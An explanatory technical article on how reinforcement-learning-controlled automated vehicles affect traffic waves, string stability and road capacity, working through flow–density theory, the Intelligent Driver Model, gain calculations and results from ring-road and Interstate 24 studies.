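# How Automated Vehicles Trained by Reinforcement Learning Affect Traffic Flow, Stability and Road Capacity

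## Flow, density, waves and learned driving

An RL vehicle is an automated vehicle whose speed or acceleration is set by a program trained with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. A person may still steer. Traffic engineers are interested in RL vehicles mainly because they affect the cars behind them. Drivers on a single lane cannot overtake, so those behind an RL vehicle have to adjust to its speed. If it slows gently where a person would brake hard, they can slow more gently too.

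Such cars drive in mixed traffic, where automated and human-driven vehicles share the road. The penetration rate is the share of vehicles that are automated, so at 4%, one car in 25 is automated. Judging whether so few cars can smooth traffic on a whole road, and what the drawbacks are, requires traffic theory that is much older than machine learning.

### Flow, density and speed

Flow is the number of vehicles that pass a fixed point per hour. Density is the number of vehicles on each kilometre of road, and speed is their average speed. The three obey one equation:

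flow = density × speed

If a lane has 15 vehicles per kilometre, all driving at 120 km/h, a roadside observer sees every vehicle from the 120 km upstream pass in one hour. That stretch holds 15 × 120 = 1,800 vehicles, so the flow is 1,800 vehicles per hour.

The fundamental diagram is the curve relating flow to density on a road, and in its simplest form it is a triangle. On the left side, the free branch, everyone has room to drive at the free speed, so flow rises in a straight line from zero as cars are added. The flow at the tip is the capacity, the highest flow the lane can carry, and the density there is the critical density. On the right side, the congested branch, cars are so close together that drivers must slow down, and each added car lowers the flow until traffic stops at the jam density.

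The congested side follows from how much road each car takes up. A car of length l, with a standstill gap s₀ and a time gap T (the time the car needs at its current speed to cover the distance to the bumper ahead), occupies l + s₀ + vT metres at speed v. Density is one divided by that length. Solving for speed and multiplying by density gives the formula that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, derived for the triangular case:

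flow = the smaller of v₀ × density and [1 − density × (l + s₀)] / T

With 5-metre cars, a standstill gap of 2 metres, a time gap of 1.6 seconds and a free speed v₀ of 120 km/h, capacity is about 1,990 vehicles per hour, at a density of 16.6 vehicles per kilometre. The jam density is 143 vehicles per kilometre. A flow of 1,000 vehicles per hour can occur with either 8 vehicles per kilometre travelling at 120 km/h or 79 vehicles per kilometre travelling at under 13 km/h, so a vehicle count alone is not enough to tell free-flowing traffic from congestion.

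Real traffic fits the triangle only roughly. *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013) plots a month of detector data from Japan's Tomei expressway. Up to about 25 cars per kilometre, the points lie close to a single line. At higher densities they scatter widely, so the triangle's congested branch is an average of them. At intermediate densities, both free and jammed traffic occur.

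### How fast a wave moves

Where two kinds of traffic meet, say free traffic and a queue, the boundary between them usually moves. Its speed follows from counting cars. Let the boundary move at speed w, with density k₁ and flow q₁ on the upstream side and k₂ and q₂ on the downstream side. Cars cross into the boundary at a rate of q₁ − w·k₁ and come out on the other side at q₂ − w·k₂. No car vanishes on the way, so the two rates are equal, and

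w = (q₂ − q₁) / (k₂ − k₁)

This is the shockwave speed, the change in flow divided by the change in density. Suppose the traffic from the first example, with a flow of 1,800 vehicles per hour and a density of 15 vehicles per kilometre, reaches a stationary queue with a density of 143 vehicles per kilometre. The boundary between them moves at (0 − 1,800) / (143 − 15), or about −14 km/h. The minus sign means upstream, against the direction of travel. The boundary moves this way because new cars keep joining the back of the queue.

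The front of the queue also moves backwards as the first cars drive off. If they leave at the full capacity of 1,990 vehicles per hour, the same formula gives a backward speed of about 16 km/h. The front then moves back faster than the tail, and the queue slowly clears. But Treiber and colleagues put the capacity drop, the loss of flow once traffic has broken down, at typically around 20%. With an outflow 20% lower, the front moves back at only 12 km/h, slower than the tail, so the queue grows even though the approaching flow is below the lane's nominal capacity.

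### Jams without an accident

Many jams have no visible cause. A stop-and-go wave is a band of slow traffic that travels backwards along the road while cars drive forwards through it. Drivers brake, creep and speed up again without passing a crash or a closed lane. Researchers long disagreed about whether such jams always had a hidden cause, such as an overlooked merge or hill.

In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama, a physicist at Nagoya University, and colleagues tested whether a traffic jam would form without a junction, hill or second lane to cause it. *An accident?* (Institute of Physics, 2008) reports that they put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round and asked the drivers to keep a steady 30 km/h. The cars started evenly spaced and at first traffic flowed freely. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) reports that a jam had formed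 by itself roughly ten minutes later. Some cars almost stopped while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car ahead, according to *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model* in the mathematics magazine Plus. The cluster of slow cars travelled backwards round the ring at the same speed as a jam on a real highway.

Ordinary driving is enough to start a traffic wave. When one driver slows slightly, the next reacts a moment late and has to brake a little harder, and the one behind brakes harder still. String stability describes whether such a disturbance grows or shrinks as it passes from car to car.

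Whether waves form depends largely on density. Sugiyama's ring held about 96 cars per kilometre. Tadaki and colleagues, from the same group, later ran 10 to 40 identical cars round a 314-metre circle in the Nagoya Dome and tracked them with a laser scanner. Traffic flowed smoothly with 25 cars, but with 30 a cluster of stopped or nearly stopped cars moved backwards at about 20 km/h. They put the critical density between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre for traffic with a free speed of about 40 km/h. They considered this consistent with 25 per kilometre on an expressway, where cars drive three times as fast and need three times the room. In the triangular diagram, a wave in congested traffic moves at (l + s₀)/T, which is about 16 km/h for a time gap T of 1.6 seconds and 20 km/h for 1.25 seconds. Closer following is therefore one possible reason why the ring's waves moved faster than the 15 km/h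 that Treiber and colleagues give for German freeways.

Driving style also matters. On the first of the two days in the Dome, the drivers were extremely cautious, and speed fluctuations did not rise with density, even with 40 cars on the track. Tadaki and colleagues left that day's main sessions out of their analysis because the drivers did not seem to be driving at the speed they wanted. The results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to calm traffic by changing how a few cars drive.

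Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the ring test in the United States with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre track, and waves appeared in every run. They told drivers to catch up whenever a gap opened, which kept the drivers from smoothing the traffic on purpose and probably also made waves more likely. Ring tests show that a jam can form without a bottleneck, but on the freeways that Treiber and colleagues reviewed, most breakdowns began upstream of one, such as an on-ramp, a lane closure or a climb.

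### A formula for the human driver

To test an automated car in simulation, researchers need simulated people around it. The usual choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber and colleagues presented in the same paper. Its inputs are the driver's speed v, the bumper-to-bumper gap s and the closing speed Δv, which is positive when the driver is catching up with the car ahead. Its output is an acceleration:

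dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + max(0, v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b)))

The quantity s\* is the gap the driver wants at that moment. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) used this form of the model to train the cars for a 100-vehicle test on Interstate 24 near Nashville.

| Symbol | Meaning | Treiber and colleagues | Jang and colleagues |
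|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 33.3 m/s | 35 m/s |
| T | time gap the driver keeps in steady following | 1.6 s | 1.24 s |
| a | strongest acceleration, from standstill | 0.73 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² |
| b | braking the driver finds comfortable | 1.67 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| δ | how long the driver keeps accelerating hard before easing off near v₀ | 4 | 4 |
| s₀ | gap left when standing still | 2 m | 2 m |

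On an empty road the last term of the first equation vanishes and the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. In steady following the acceleration is zero, and the gap settles slightly above s₀ + vT. With the Interstate 24 values and a speed of 20 m/s (72 km/h), the gap is about 28 metres. The closing-speed term makes the car brake when it approaches a slower one. If the same driver is catching up at 5 m/s, the desired gap rises from 27 to 58 metres, and the car brakes long before it gets close.

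Treiber and colleagues found that simulated traffic becomes less stable when drivers accelerate more slowly (smaller a), follow more closely (smaller T) or accept harder braking (larger b). Of these three, only T changes the fundamental diagram. Two populations of drivers can therefore have the same road capacity even though only one produces waves.

Jang and colleagues chose values that make waves grow, because a wave-damping car would have nothing to damp on a simulated road without waves. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) write that rule-based models such as the IDM capture important aggregate traffic patterns but poorly reproduce how much individual drivers vary and adapt. Simulations with IDM drivers are therefore more reliable evidence about waves than about how a particular person will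 react to an unusual gap.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning repeats a loop of observation, action and reward. At each time step, the policy, a function that is usually a neural network, receives an observation and turns it into an action. In one controller that Jang and colleagues designed, the observation consisted mainly of the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead, the gap between them, and target speeds for the road ahead from a central server. The action was an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s². After each action, a simulator moves every vehicle forward by one time step and returns a reward, a number that the designers have defined so that better driving scores higher.

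Training repeats such simulated drives many times. The network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, θ, and after each batch of drives the training algorithm changes them to make actions that led to a high total reward more likely. It seeks the θ that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because training doesn't rely on examples of good driving, it can find strategies that no engineer thought of. It can just as easily find useless strategies that score well under a poorly designed reward. If the reward counted only fuel use, for example, the best policy would be to stay parked. Rahmani and colleagues add that training takes millions of interactions, so in practice it happens in simulation, and that a policy can behave differently on the road than in the simulator.

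### Cruise control, written rules and learned policies

Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which many production cars already have, also adjusts speed to the car ahead. The driver picks a maximum speed and one of a few following distances, and the system keeps to them without regard to the traffic behind. On the Nissan Rogues in the Interstate 24 test, the three distance settings correspond to time gaps of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds.

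A hand-written controller can have that aim. Stern and colleagues wrote one, called FollowerStopper, for their ring. An operator gives it a desired speed close to the average speed of the traffic. While the gap is large, the car drives at that speed regardless of surges and slowdowns ahead. As the gap shrinks, the commanded speed shifts first towards the leader's speed and then towards zero. With the default settings that Jang and colleagues list, this shift starts at a gap of 6 metres and the commanded speed reaches zero at 4.5 metres, and both distances grow with the square of the closing speed. Anyone can work out from the formula what the car will do at a given gap. The formula's weakness is that somebody has to supply the right desired speed.

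With an RL vehicle, the engineers write the reward, the list of observations and the simulator, and training produces the driving rule. Because the rule is a network rather than a readable formula, they have to learn what it does by running it through many situations. In practice, the three types also overlap. In the acceleration controller, one hand-written rule overrode the network to brake the car when the gap became unsafe, and another overrode it to speed the car up when the gap exceeded 120 metres or six seconds, whichever was longer. In the version that Jang and colleagues put on Interstate 24, the policy chose only the speed and distance settings of the car's own ACC, which controlled the throttle and followed the vehicle ahead.

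### Four outcomes

Researchers judge these cars by four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Traffic is stable if a disturbance in speed dies out, rather than grows, as it travels back through the vehicles. Throughput is the flow a road section delivers in a given period, which can be well below its capacity. Average speed determines how long a trip takes. Fuel use, the amount vehicles burn per kilometre or mile, depends heavily on how often they brake and accelerate.

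A car can improve one of these and damage another. Jang and colleagues simulated an RL policy for low speeds at a 4% penetration rate in three kinds of traffic, and compared it with the same traffic without automated cars. These are the results with one of the two systems they tried for supplying target speeds:

| Traffic | Fuel per mile | Throughput | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | −8.2% | +14.3% | +8.1% |
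| Shockwave | −23.2% | +2.8% | −2.2% |
| Free flow | −29.5% | +1.4% | −34.3% |

At the bottleneck, every measure improved. In the shockwave case, drivers used almost a quarter less fuel but arrived slightly later. The policy saved the most fuel in free flow, but it failed as a way to run a motorway because it slowed traffic by a third on an uncongested road. Reporting only fuel use would have hidden this failure. Jang and colleagues kept this policy for speeds below 60 miles per hour and trained a second one for higher speeds.

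## When a small speed change grows into a wave

A short calculation on any formula for a driver's acceleration, such as the IDM, shows whether small speed disturbances grow from car to car and how fast. It also shows how strongly an automated car must damp them to offset the growth caused by the human drivers behind it.

### From a driving rule to a gain

Take a rule in which a driver's acceleration depends on the gap h to the car ahead, the rate ḣ at which that gap is opening, and the driver's own speed v:

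acceleration = f(h, ḣ, v)

The IDM has this form, since its closing speed Δv is simply −ḣ. In steady following every car drives at the same speed, every gap stays constant and f is zero. Close to that state, three slopes are enough to describe the rule:

- f_h is the extra acceleration for each extra metre of gap. It is positive.
- f_ḣ is the extra acceleration for each metre per second at which the gap is opening. It is also positive.
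- f_v is the change in acceleration for each metre per second of the driver's own speed. It is negative, because a faster driver wants a longer gap and has less reason to speed up.

Replacing the full rule with its slopes is called linearisation, and it is accurate only for small disturbances. Let u be the amount by which the follower's speed departs from the steady speed, and u_L the same for the leader. Suppose the leader's speed swings up and down with angular frequency ω, which is 2π divided by the duration of one swing. In the usual complex notation, where i is the square root of −1, the follower's acceleration is iωu and the change in the gap is (u_L − u)/(iω). The linearised rule then reads

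iωu = f_h (u_L − u)/(iω) + f_ḣ (u_L − u) + f_v u

and solving it for u/u_L gives

F(ω) = (f_h + iω f_ḣ) / (f_h − ω² + iω (f_ḣ − f_v))

The magnitude of F is the gain, which is the size of the follower's speed oscillation divided by the leader's. Cui, Seibold and colleagues (2017) derive the same ratio in *Stabilizing Traffic Flow via a Single Autonomous Vehicle*.

The gain exceeds 1 when the numerator of F is larger than the denominator. Squaring both and subtracting leaves

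denominator² − numerator² = ω² × (ω² + f_v² − 2 f_v f_ḣ − 2 f_h)

For the gain to stay at or below 1 at every frequency, the bracket must never be negative. The term ω² only helps, and it vanishes for very slow oscillations, so the rest of the bracket decides the matter. Divided by two, it gives the condition for string stability:

f_v²/2 − f_v · f_ḣ − f_h ≥ 0

Only the last term reduces stability. A driver who reacts mainly to the size of the gap brakes only after it has shrunk, and must then drive more slowly than the leader to reopen it. A driver who reacts to how fast the gap is changing brakes as soon as the leader does and has less of the gap to recover.

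### The Interstate 24 drivers

The IDM drivers that Jang and colleagues simulated for the Interstate 24 test show how this works out. At a steady speed v, with s\* = s₀ + vT, their gap is h = s\* / √(1 − (v/v₀)⁴), and the slopes are

f_h = 2a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴] / h

f_ḣ = √(a/b) × v × s\* / h²

f_v = −4a v³/v₀⁴ − 2aT s\* / h²

With the parameter values already listed for Jang and colleagues, they come to:

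| Speed (m/s) | Steady gap (m) | f_h | f_ḣ | f_v | Stability sum | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.2 | 0.317 | 0.491 | −0.393 | −0.046 | 1.010 |
| 10 | 14.4 | 0.179 | 0.556 | −0.226 | −0.028 | 1.010 |
| 15 | 21.0 | 0.120 | 0.567 | −0.163 | −0.014 | 1.005 |
| 20 | 28.4 | 0.082 | 0.538 | −0.135 | −0.0001 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 38.4 | 0.050 | 0.452 | −0.126 | +0.015 | never above 1 |

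At 10 m/s (36 km/h) the three terms of the sum are 0.026, 0.126 and −0.179, so the response to the gap outweighs the other two and traffic is unstable. At 25 m/s traffic is stable, and drivers with the same habits damp the waves they would make in denser, slower traffic. The dividing line is almost exactly 20 m/s (72 km/h).

The formulas also explain Treiber and colleagues' findings about driving style. Raising b lowers f_ḣ, so drivers react less to closing speed. Reducing T shortens the gap, which raises f_h by more than it raises the stabilising terms. Reducing a weakens all three slopes, but the stabilising terms shrink faster because they contain products of slopes.

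At 10 m/s, these drivers amplify only oscillations with periods longer than about 27 seconds. They reduce a 10-second oscillation to 73% of its size. The gain is highest, at 1.0097, for a period of about 40 seconds (0.157 radians per second). At that frequency, each driver repeats the leader's speed change about 1.4 seconds later. With 5-metre cars, this delay makes the disturbance travel backwards along the road at about 14 km/h, close to the 15 km/h that Treiber and colleagues give for waves on German freeways.

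### How one per cent per car adds up

No driver would notice a gain of 1.0097, which turns a swing of 1 m/s into one of 1.01 m/s, but gains multiply down a line of cars. The head-to-tail gain is the size of the last car's oscillation divided by the first car's, and it equals the product of all the gains along the line. For 100 identical followers it is 1.0097 to the power of 100, or about 2.6. A swing of 1 m/s would need about 240 followers, a line about 4.6 km long, to grow to 10 m/s, which is enough to stop traffic moving at 36 km/h. The linear formula is only a rough guide for swings that large, but it explains how a jam can form well behind the place where anyone braked hard.

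Because gains multiply from car to car, one automated car can offset the amplification of many human drivers. If it has a gain of 0.5 at the worst frequency, it halves the oscillation, and it takes about 72 human-driven cars behind it to double the oscillation again. A few per cent of vehicles might therefore be enough to keep waves from growing. In the simulator where Jang and colleagues evaluated their policies, each automated car had 24 human followers. Those 24 multiply the worst oscillation by about 1.26, so the automated car needs a gain of no more than 0.79 to cancel their effect.

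Traffic can therefore be stable overall even when most drivers are not. Hayat, Piccoli and Xiang (2022), in *Stability of multi-population traffic flows*, prove that when stable and unstable drivers share a ring road, small disturbances die out if the share of stable drivers is above a critical value. If the share is lower, waves appear once there are enough cars. For the driving parameters they consider reasonable, however, the critical share is very high, and a small minority of aggressive drivers can destabilise an otherwise very stable flow.

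Despite that result, a few per cent of automated cars may still be enough, because they can damp waves much more strongly than the stable drivers in that case. A driver with a gain of 0.99 only just makes up for one with a gain of 1.01, whereas a car built to damp waves can have a gain of 0.5. Hayat and colleagues' formula for the critical share indicates that cars are effective in small numbers if they have a small f_h, meaning that they respond little to the size of the gap except for safety.

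### What damping costs in road space

A car that smooths its speed has to let the gap ahead vary. Suppose the leader's speed swings by 3 m/s above and below its average at the worst frequency, 0.157 radians per second, and the automated car follows in step with a swing of only 1.5 m/s. The difference between their speeds then swings by 1.5 m/s, and the gap by

1.5 / 0.157 ≈ 9.5 metres

above and below its average, about 19 metres from shortest to longest. The steady gap of a human driver at 10 m/s is 14.4 metres. If the automated car kept the same average, its gap would shrink to about 5 metres in each cycle. To avoid ever being closer than 14.4 metres, it would need an average gap of about 24 metres.

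A human follower in the same position also lets the gap vary, by about 4.2 metres each way, because of the 1.4-second delay. Halving this oscillation requires the gap to vary by at least 9.5 metres each way, and more if the car lags behind its leader's rhythm. The required variation is proportional to the duration of the oscillation. Halving an 80-second oscillation of the same size would take 19 metres each way, and flattening it completely would take 38.

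A car does not need to keep the extra gap all the time. If it is warned of a slowdown ahead, it can ease off early and open the gap in time. With only its own sensors, it must either always keep the extra gap or brake along with the other cars. One way to provide the warning is to send target speeds from a central server, as Jang and colleagues did.

### One automated car and many human drivers

Cui and colleagues studied how many identical human drivers a single automated car can stabilise on a one-lane ring road without ramps. A ring with n cars, one of them automated, behaves like an endless straight road on which every n-th car is automated.

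Cui and colleagues' simplest controller follows the human driving rule and adds one term, c × (v_eq − v), which pulls the car towards v_eq, the speed at which the whole ring would flow evenly. The constant c sets how strong the pull is. With c = 1, the car brakes by an extra 1 m/s² for every metre per second it is above v_eq. They proved that, for any number of human drivers, a large enough c makes every small disturbance die out eventually.

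The required c grows exponentially with the number of cars because, once c is large, doubling it roughly halves the automated car's gain, and each halving offsets only a fixed number of additional followers. For the Interstate 24 drivers at 10 m/s, the stability condition allows 17 human drivers per automated car when c = 0.5 and 41 when c = 1.

Real cars cannot brake or accelerate without limit, and Bahavarnia and Taha (2024), in *How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?*, build this into the theory. They put upper and lower bounds on the automated car's three slopes and search for the setting that needs the fewest automated cars. For each frequency that human drivers amplify, they divide the logarithm of the automated car's damping by the logarithm of a human driver's amplification. The result is the number of human drivers that one automated car can offset at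 that frequency. The smallest such number, J, is the one that counts, and the minimum penetration rate is

1 / (J + 1)

When the slopes are bounded, J is finite, so a given number of automated cars can stabilise only a limited number of human drivers. Wider bounds reduce the share of automated cars needed, but traffic then took longer to settle in the simulations.

Cui and colleagues considered their own result contrary to common sense, which says that a single car could not stabilise an enormous ring. They did not think the large c was the problem, because a strong response to a tiny deviation is still gentle. The problem is that a disturbance can grow before it reaches the automated car. If it starts just behind that car, it first passes through nearly every human driver on the ring, and each one enlarges it. They simulated 44 cars with four values of c. The three larger values stabilised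 the ring, and the largest removed the disturbance almost completely when it reached the automated car, but in all four runs the disturbance had already grown to the same peak.

Drivers on real roads disturb traffic constantly. When Cui and colleagues added random noise to every car's acceleration, the typical deviation from steady speed grew exponentially with distance behind the automated car. They concluded that one automated car can probably keep 20 to 40 vehicles moving steadily, a penetration rate of 2.5% to 5%. This estimate depends on how unstable the human drivers are, and Cui and colleagues chose parameters that reproduce the waves in Sugiyama's ring experiment. The Interstate 24 drivers, with a gain of 1.0097, would amplify a disturbance by less than 50% over 40 cars, so an automated car might keep a longer line of them steady.

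Noise is also a reason to spread the automated cars out. Hayat and colleagues proved that the order of the cars has no effect on whether disturbances eventually die out, because the product of their gains is the same in any order. The order does affect how large a disturbance becomes on the way. If four automated cars are spread evenly among 96 of the Interstate 24 drivers, each stretch of 24 human followers enlarges the worst oscillation by a factor of 1.26. If the four drive one behind the other, the 96 human drivers form a single stretch and the factor is 2.5.

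### What one car can and cannot control

Cui and colleagues tested particular controllers. Control theory has two terms for the more general question of what any controller could do. A system is controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other. It is stabilisable if every part of its behaviour that the inputs cannot influence is stable on its own.

Zheng, Wang and Li (2018), in *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed a ring with identical human drivers and one automated car whose acceleration engineers can set freely. They proved that such traffic is stabilisable, though not completely controllable, however many human drivers there are. The only thing the car cannot change is the sum of all the gaps, which is fixed by the length of the ring and so cannot grow into a wave.

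Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Controllability Analysis and Optimal Control of Mixed Traffic Flow*, extended the proof to human drivers who differ from one another. The extended proof requires a condition on the drivers' slopes, which randomly chosen drivers satisfy with probability one. Earlier theoretical work had often found that automated cars must make up a minimum share of traffic. Wang and colleagues point out that such results usually assumed one particular controller, often a form of cruise control, and so understated what automated cars can do in principle. In their simulation, with 19 differing human drivers and one automated car that received data from five vehicles ahead and five behind, a wave formed within 300 seconds. Once switched on, the controller removed the wave in about 100 seconds, but the wave came back when they switched the controller off.

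Zheng and colleagues report that one automated car in 20 can raise the speed of the whole ring by 6%, a gain that is easy to mistake for wave damping. Because the gaps on the ring add up to a fixed total, an automated car that follows more closely than a human would leaves more room for the human drivers, who then drive faster. In the ring that Wang and colleagues simulated, 20 cars share 400 metres, and the average driver takes up 20 metres at 15 m/s and 20.6 metres at 16 m/s. Nineteen such drivers at 16 m/s leave 7.9 metres for the automated car, a time gap of at most half a second. Wang and colleagues warn that a higher target speed shortens the automated car's spacing and raises the risk of a rear-end collision.

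To damp a wave, an automated car needs to keep extra space ahead of it. If it keeps 30 metres instead of 20 on the same ring, each human driver has about half a metre less space and the steady speed falls by about 5.5%, so the traffic becomes more stable but slower. When Wang and colleagues simulated sudden braking, FollowerStopper left a gap of more than 50 metres for a time, while their own controller, which uses information about the surrounding traffic, kept a moderate gap. They add that careful tuning might improve FollowerStopper's result.

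### Where the proofs stop applying

All these results concern small disturbances. In a linear model, a disturbance can grow forever, but real waves stop growing once traffic stands still. More seriously, traffic that is stable against small disturbances can still break down after a large one. Interstate 24 drivers at 25 m/s damp a slight slowdown, but if someone brakes hard enough to bring the cars behind below 20 m/s, those cars enter the range in which they amplify slow oscillations, and a wave can grow from there. A neural-network policy also has slopes, at least near a steady speed, so engineers can calculate its gain for small disturbances, but this calculation does not show how the car will react to an emergency stop.

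The proofs also leave out lane changes. Cui and colleagues assumed that the automated car keeps the same steady gap as a human driver, reasoning that a longer gap would invite other cars to cut in. Each car that cuts in shortens the gap needed for damping, and the driver behind may have to brake.

Cui and colleagues also assumed that the car knows the right speed, v_eq, but on an open road it has to estimate this speed. With the Interstate 24 slopes at 10 m/s and c = 1, a target that is 1 m/s too low makes the car settle 5.6 metres further back than a human driver would. A target that is 1 m/s too high makes it follow 5.6 metres closer, unless a safety rule prevents this. Wang and colleagues found that traffic on a ring still becomes stable when the automated car's desired spacing doesn't match its target speed, but it settles at a different speed from the intended one.

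Wang and colleagues note that their controllability result for a closed ring may not carry over to a straight road, where nothing fixes the sum of the gaps. Except when drivers change lanes, an automated car on a straight road affects only the traffic behind it. On a ring, the cars ahead are also the cars behind, so the automated car gets repeated chances to damp the same wave.

Small rings can also make traffic look more stable than it is. Hayat and colleagues proved that a ring with few cars may be stable even though a larger one with the same density and mix of drivers is not. A closed ring can hold only a whole number of waves, and the slow oscillations that grow have long wavelengths, so they may not fit on a small ring. For the Interstate 24 drivers at 10 m/s, a growing wave fits only on a ring of at least 19 cars. Researchers who tested 15 of these drivers on a ring would wrongly conclude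 that they do not cause waves.

The models also leave out delays. The simulated human drivers react instantly, and the automated car carries out each acceleration command at once. Wang and colleagues list drivers' reaction time and errors in the human-driver model among the topics that still need study.

### When drivers differ

The worked example used 100 copies of one driver, but real drivers keep different gaps and brake at different moments. Montanino, Monteil and Punzo (2021), in *From homogeneous to heterogeneous traffic flows*, calculated how disturbances pass through many simulated lines of cars, some with identical drivers and some with varied ones. On average, lines with varied drivers were unstable more often, but among the unstable lines, those with identical drivers were much more unstable. A simulation with identical drivers can therefore understate how often traffic is unstable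 and overstate how severe the instability is.

This may be because the drivers' gains multiply. Identical drivers all amplify the same frequency most strongly, so the head-to-tail gain at that frequency becomes large. Drivers with different habits amplify different frequencies most strongly, and some damp what others amplify. But a varied population is more likely to contain a few very unstable drivers, who can be enough to push the product of the gains above 1 at some frequency.

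The gain at each frequency describes how much energy an oscillation carries from car to car. Montanino and colleagues instead measured the depth of the largest speed drop, which they argue is more relevant to safety because it determines how hard the last driver must brake. Under some conditions, a speed drop deepens along the line even though an energy calculation shows no amplification. A controller with a gain below 1 at every frequency may therefore still let speed drops deepen from car to car.

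Differences between drivers can also affect stability. *Stability of heterogeneous linear and nonlinear car-following models* (Ehrhardt and Tordeux, 2024) gives each driver a constant bias, a fixed amount added to the acceleration. This bias does not affect stability in a linear model, because the slopes are the same at every gap. It can upset stability in a nonlinear model such as the IDM, whose slopes change with the gap and speed.

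These findings affect how far simulations of wave damping can be trusted. Jang and colleagues gave all their simulated human drivers the same unstable IDM parameters. If real drivers amplify waves less severely than these identical simulated ones, an automated car has less to smooth, and the fuel savings on the road may be smaller than in the simulator. Automated cars can't be assumed to be stable either. Jang and colleagues mention that ACC, too, can cause stop-and-go waves, and *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) found that automated followers were more prone than human ones to amplify slow oscillations in most of the conditions it examined.

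## How following distance sets road capacity

A car that damps traffic waves needs extra space ahead of it, and no other car can use that space. The lost capacity can be calculated from the time gap, the length of a car and the distance drivers leave when stopped. The same calculation gives the capacity gained when automated cars follow more closely than people do.

### Capacity from a single car's gap

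At speed v, each car takes up l + s₀ + vT metres of road: its length, its standstill gap and the distance it covers during its time gap. Dividing this length by v gives the headway, which is the time between one car's front bumper passing a roadside observer and the next car's front bumper doing so:

headway = T + (l + s₀) / v

flow = 3,600 / headway

Traffic researchers often use "time gap" and "headway" interchangeably, but the headway is always longer because it includes the time the car itself takes to pass. With 5-metre cars and a standstill gap of 2 metres, the flow in vehicles per hour is:

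| Time gap | At 36 km/h | At 90 km/h | At 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 2,120 | 2,810 | 2,980 |
| 1.5 s | 1,640 | 2,020 | 2,110 |
| 2.0 s | 1,330 | 1,580 | 1,630 |

In the triangular fundamental diagram, flow rises with speed because a faster car clears its own length sooner, so capacity is the flow at the free speed. Capacity cannot exceed 3,600/T, which is 2,400 vehicles per hour for a time gap T of 1.5 seconds. At 120 km/h, shortening that gap by a tenth of a second adds about 6% to capacity, while halving the standstill gap adds less than 2%. The car's length and standstill gap matter more in slow traffic. At 36 km/h they account for 0.7 of the 2.2 seconds between one car passing a point and the next.

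### Averaging over different cars

In steady single-lane traffic, all cars drive at the same speed even if they keep different gaps. If a share p of them are automated with headway h_A, and the human drivers have headway h_H, then

capacity = 3,600 / [p × h_A + (1 − p) × h_H]

The formula uses the average headway of the cars in the lane. Suppose a lane carries 3,000 vehicles per hour when filled with one type of car and 1,500 when filled with another. In an equal mix, the headways of 1.2 and 2.4 seconds average 1.8 seconds, so the lane carries 2,000 vehicles per hour. The average of the two capacities is 2,250, so cars that leave long gaps lower capacity by more than that average suggests.

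When few cars are automated, their following distance has only a small effect on capacity. The drivers modelled by Treiber and colleagues keep a gap of 1.6 seconds, which gives a lane a capacity of 1,990 vehicles per hour at 120 km/h. If 4% of the cars are automated and keep 1 second, capacity rises to about 2,020. If those 4% keep 3 seconds to leave room for damping traffic waves, it falls to about 1,930, a loss of 3%. A lane typically loses 20% or so of its flow once traffic has broken down, so the extra space is worthwhile if it prevents a breakdown. But when demand is already within 3% of capacity, the extra space can itself cause a breakdown.

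The formula assumes that a car keeps the same gap whatever kind of car it follows. If the gap depends on the car ahead, the average has to cover four kinds of pairs: automated behind automated, automated behind human, human behind automated and human behind human.

### An RL policy that takes its time gap as an input

Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, measured how the fundamental diagram changes when a reinforcement-learning policy drives some or all of the cars. They trained the policy on NGSIM, a US government dataset of vehicle tracks that cameras recorded ten times a second. They used 45 minutes of afternoon traffic on Interstate 80 near San Francisco from April 2005, and extracted 1,341 car-following events, 938 for training and 403 for testing.

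The policy's inputs are the car's own speed, the difference from the leader's speed, the gap and a desired time gap T. Its output is an acceleration between −4 and 2 m/s². For each training drive, the simulator picks one of the recorded leaders at random, and the policy drives the car behind it. The score stayed low for about 600 drives, rose quickly at around 700 and then levelled off. Kumar and colleagues stopped training after 2,000 drives.

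Their training algorithm was Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (TD3). Besides the policy, it trains two networks called critics, which estimate the reward that will follow from a given acceleration in a given situation. TD3 uses the lower of the two estimates because a single critic tends to overestimate the reward, and the policy would learn to exploit its errors. It also updates the policy less often than the critics, and it adds a little noise to the accelerations it evaluates so that the policy cannot exploit a narrow spike in the estimates.

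The reward is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | Value at each time step | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | (time to collision / threshold)² − 1 below a threshold, otherwise 0 | Not closing in fast on the leader |
| Gap | 1 at the desired gap s₀ + vT, less on either side | Using road space without crowding |
| Jerk | −(jerk / largest possible jerk)^¼ | Smooth changes of acceleration |
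| Speed | −((speed − limit) / limit)² above the limit, otherwise 0 | Keeping to the speed limit |
| Fuel | A steeply rising function of distance per unit of fuel | Economical driving |

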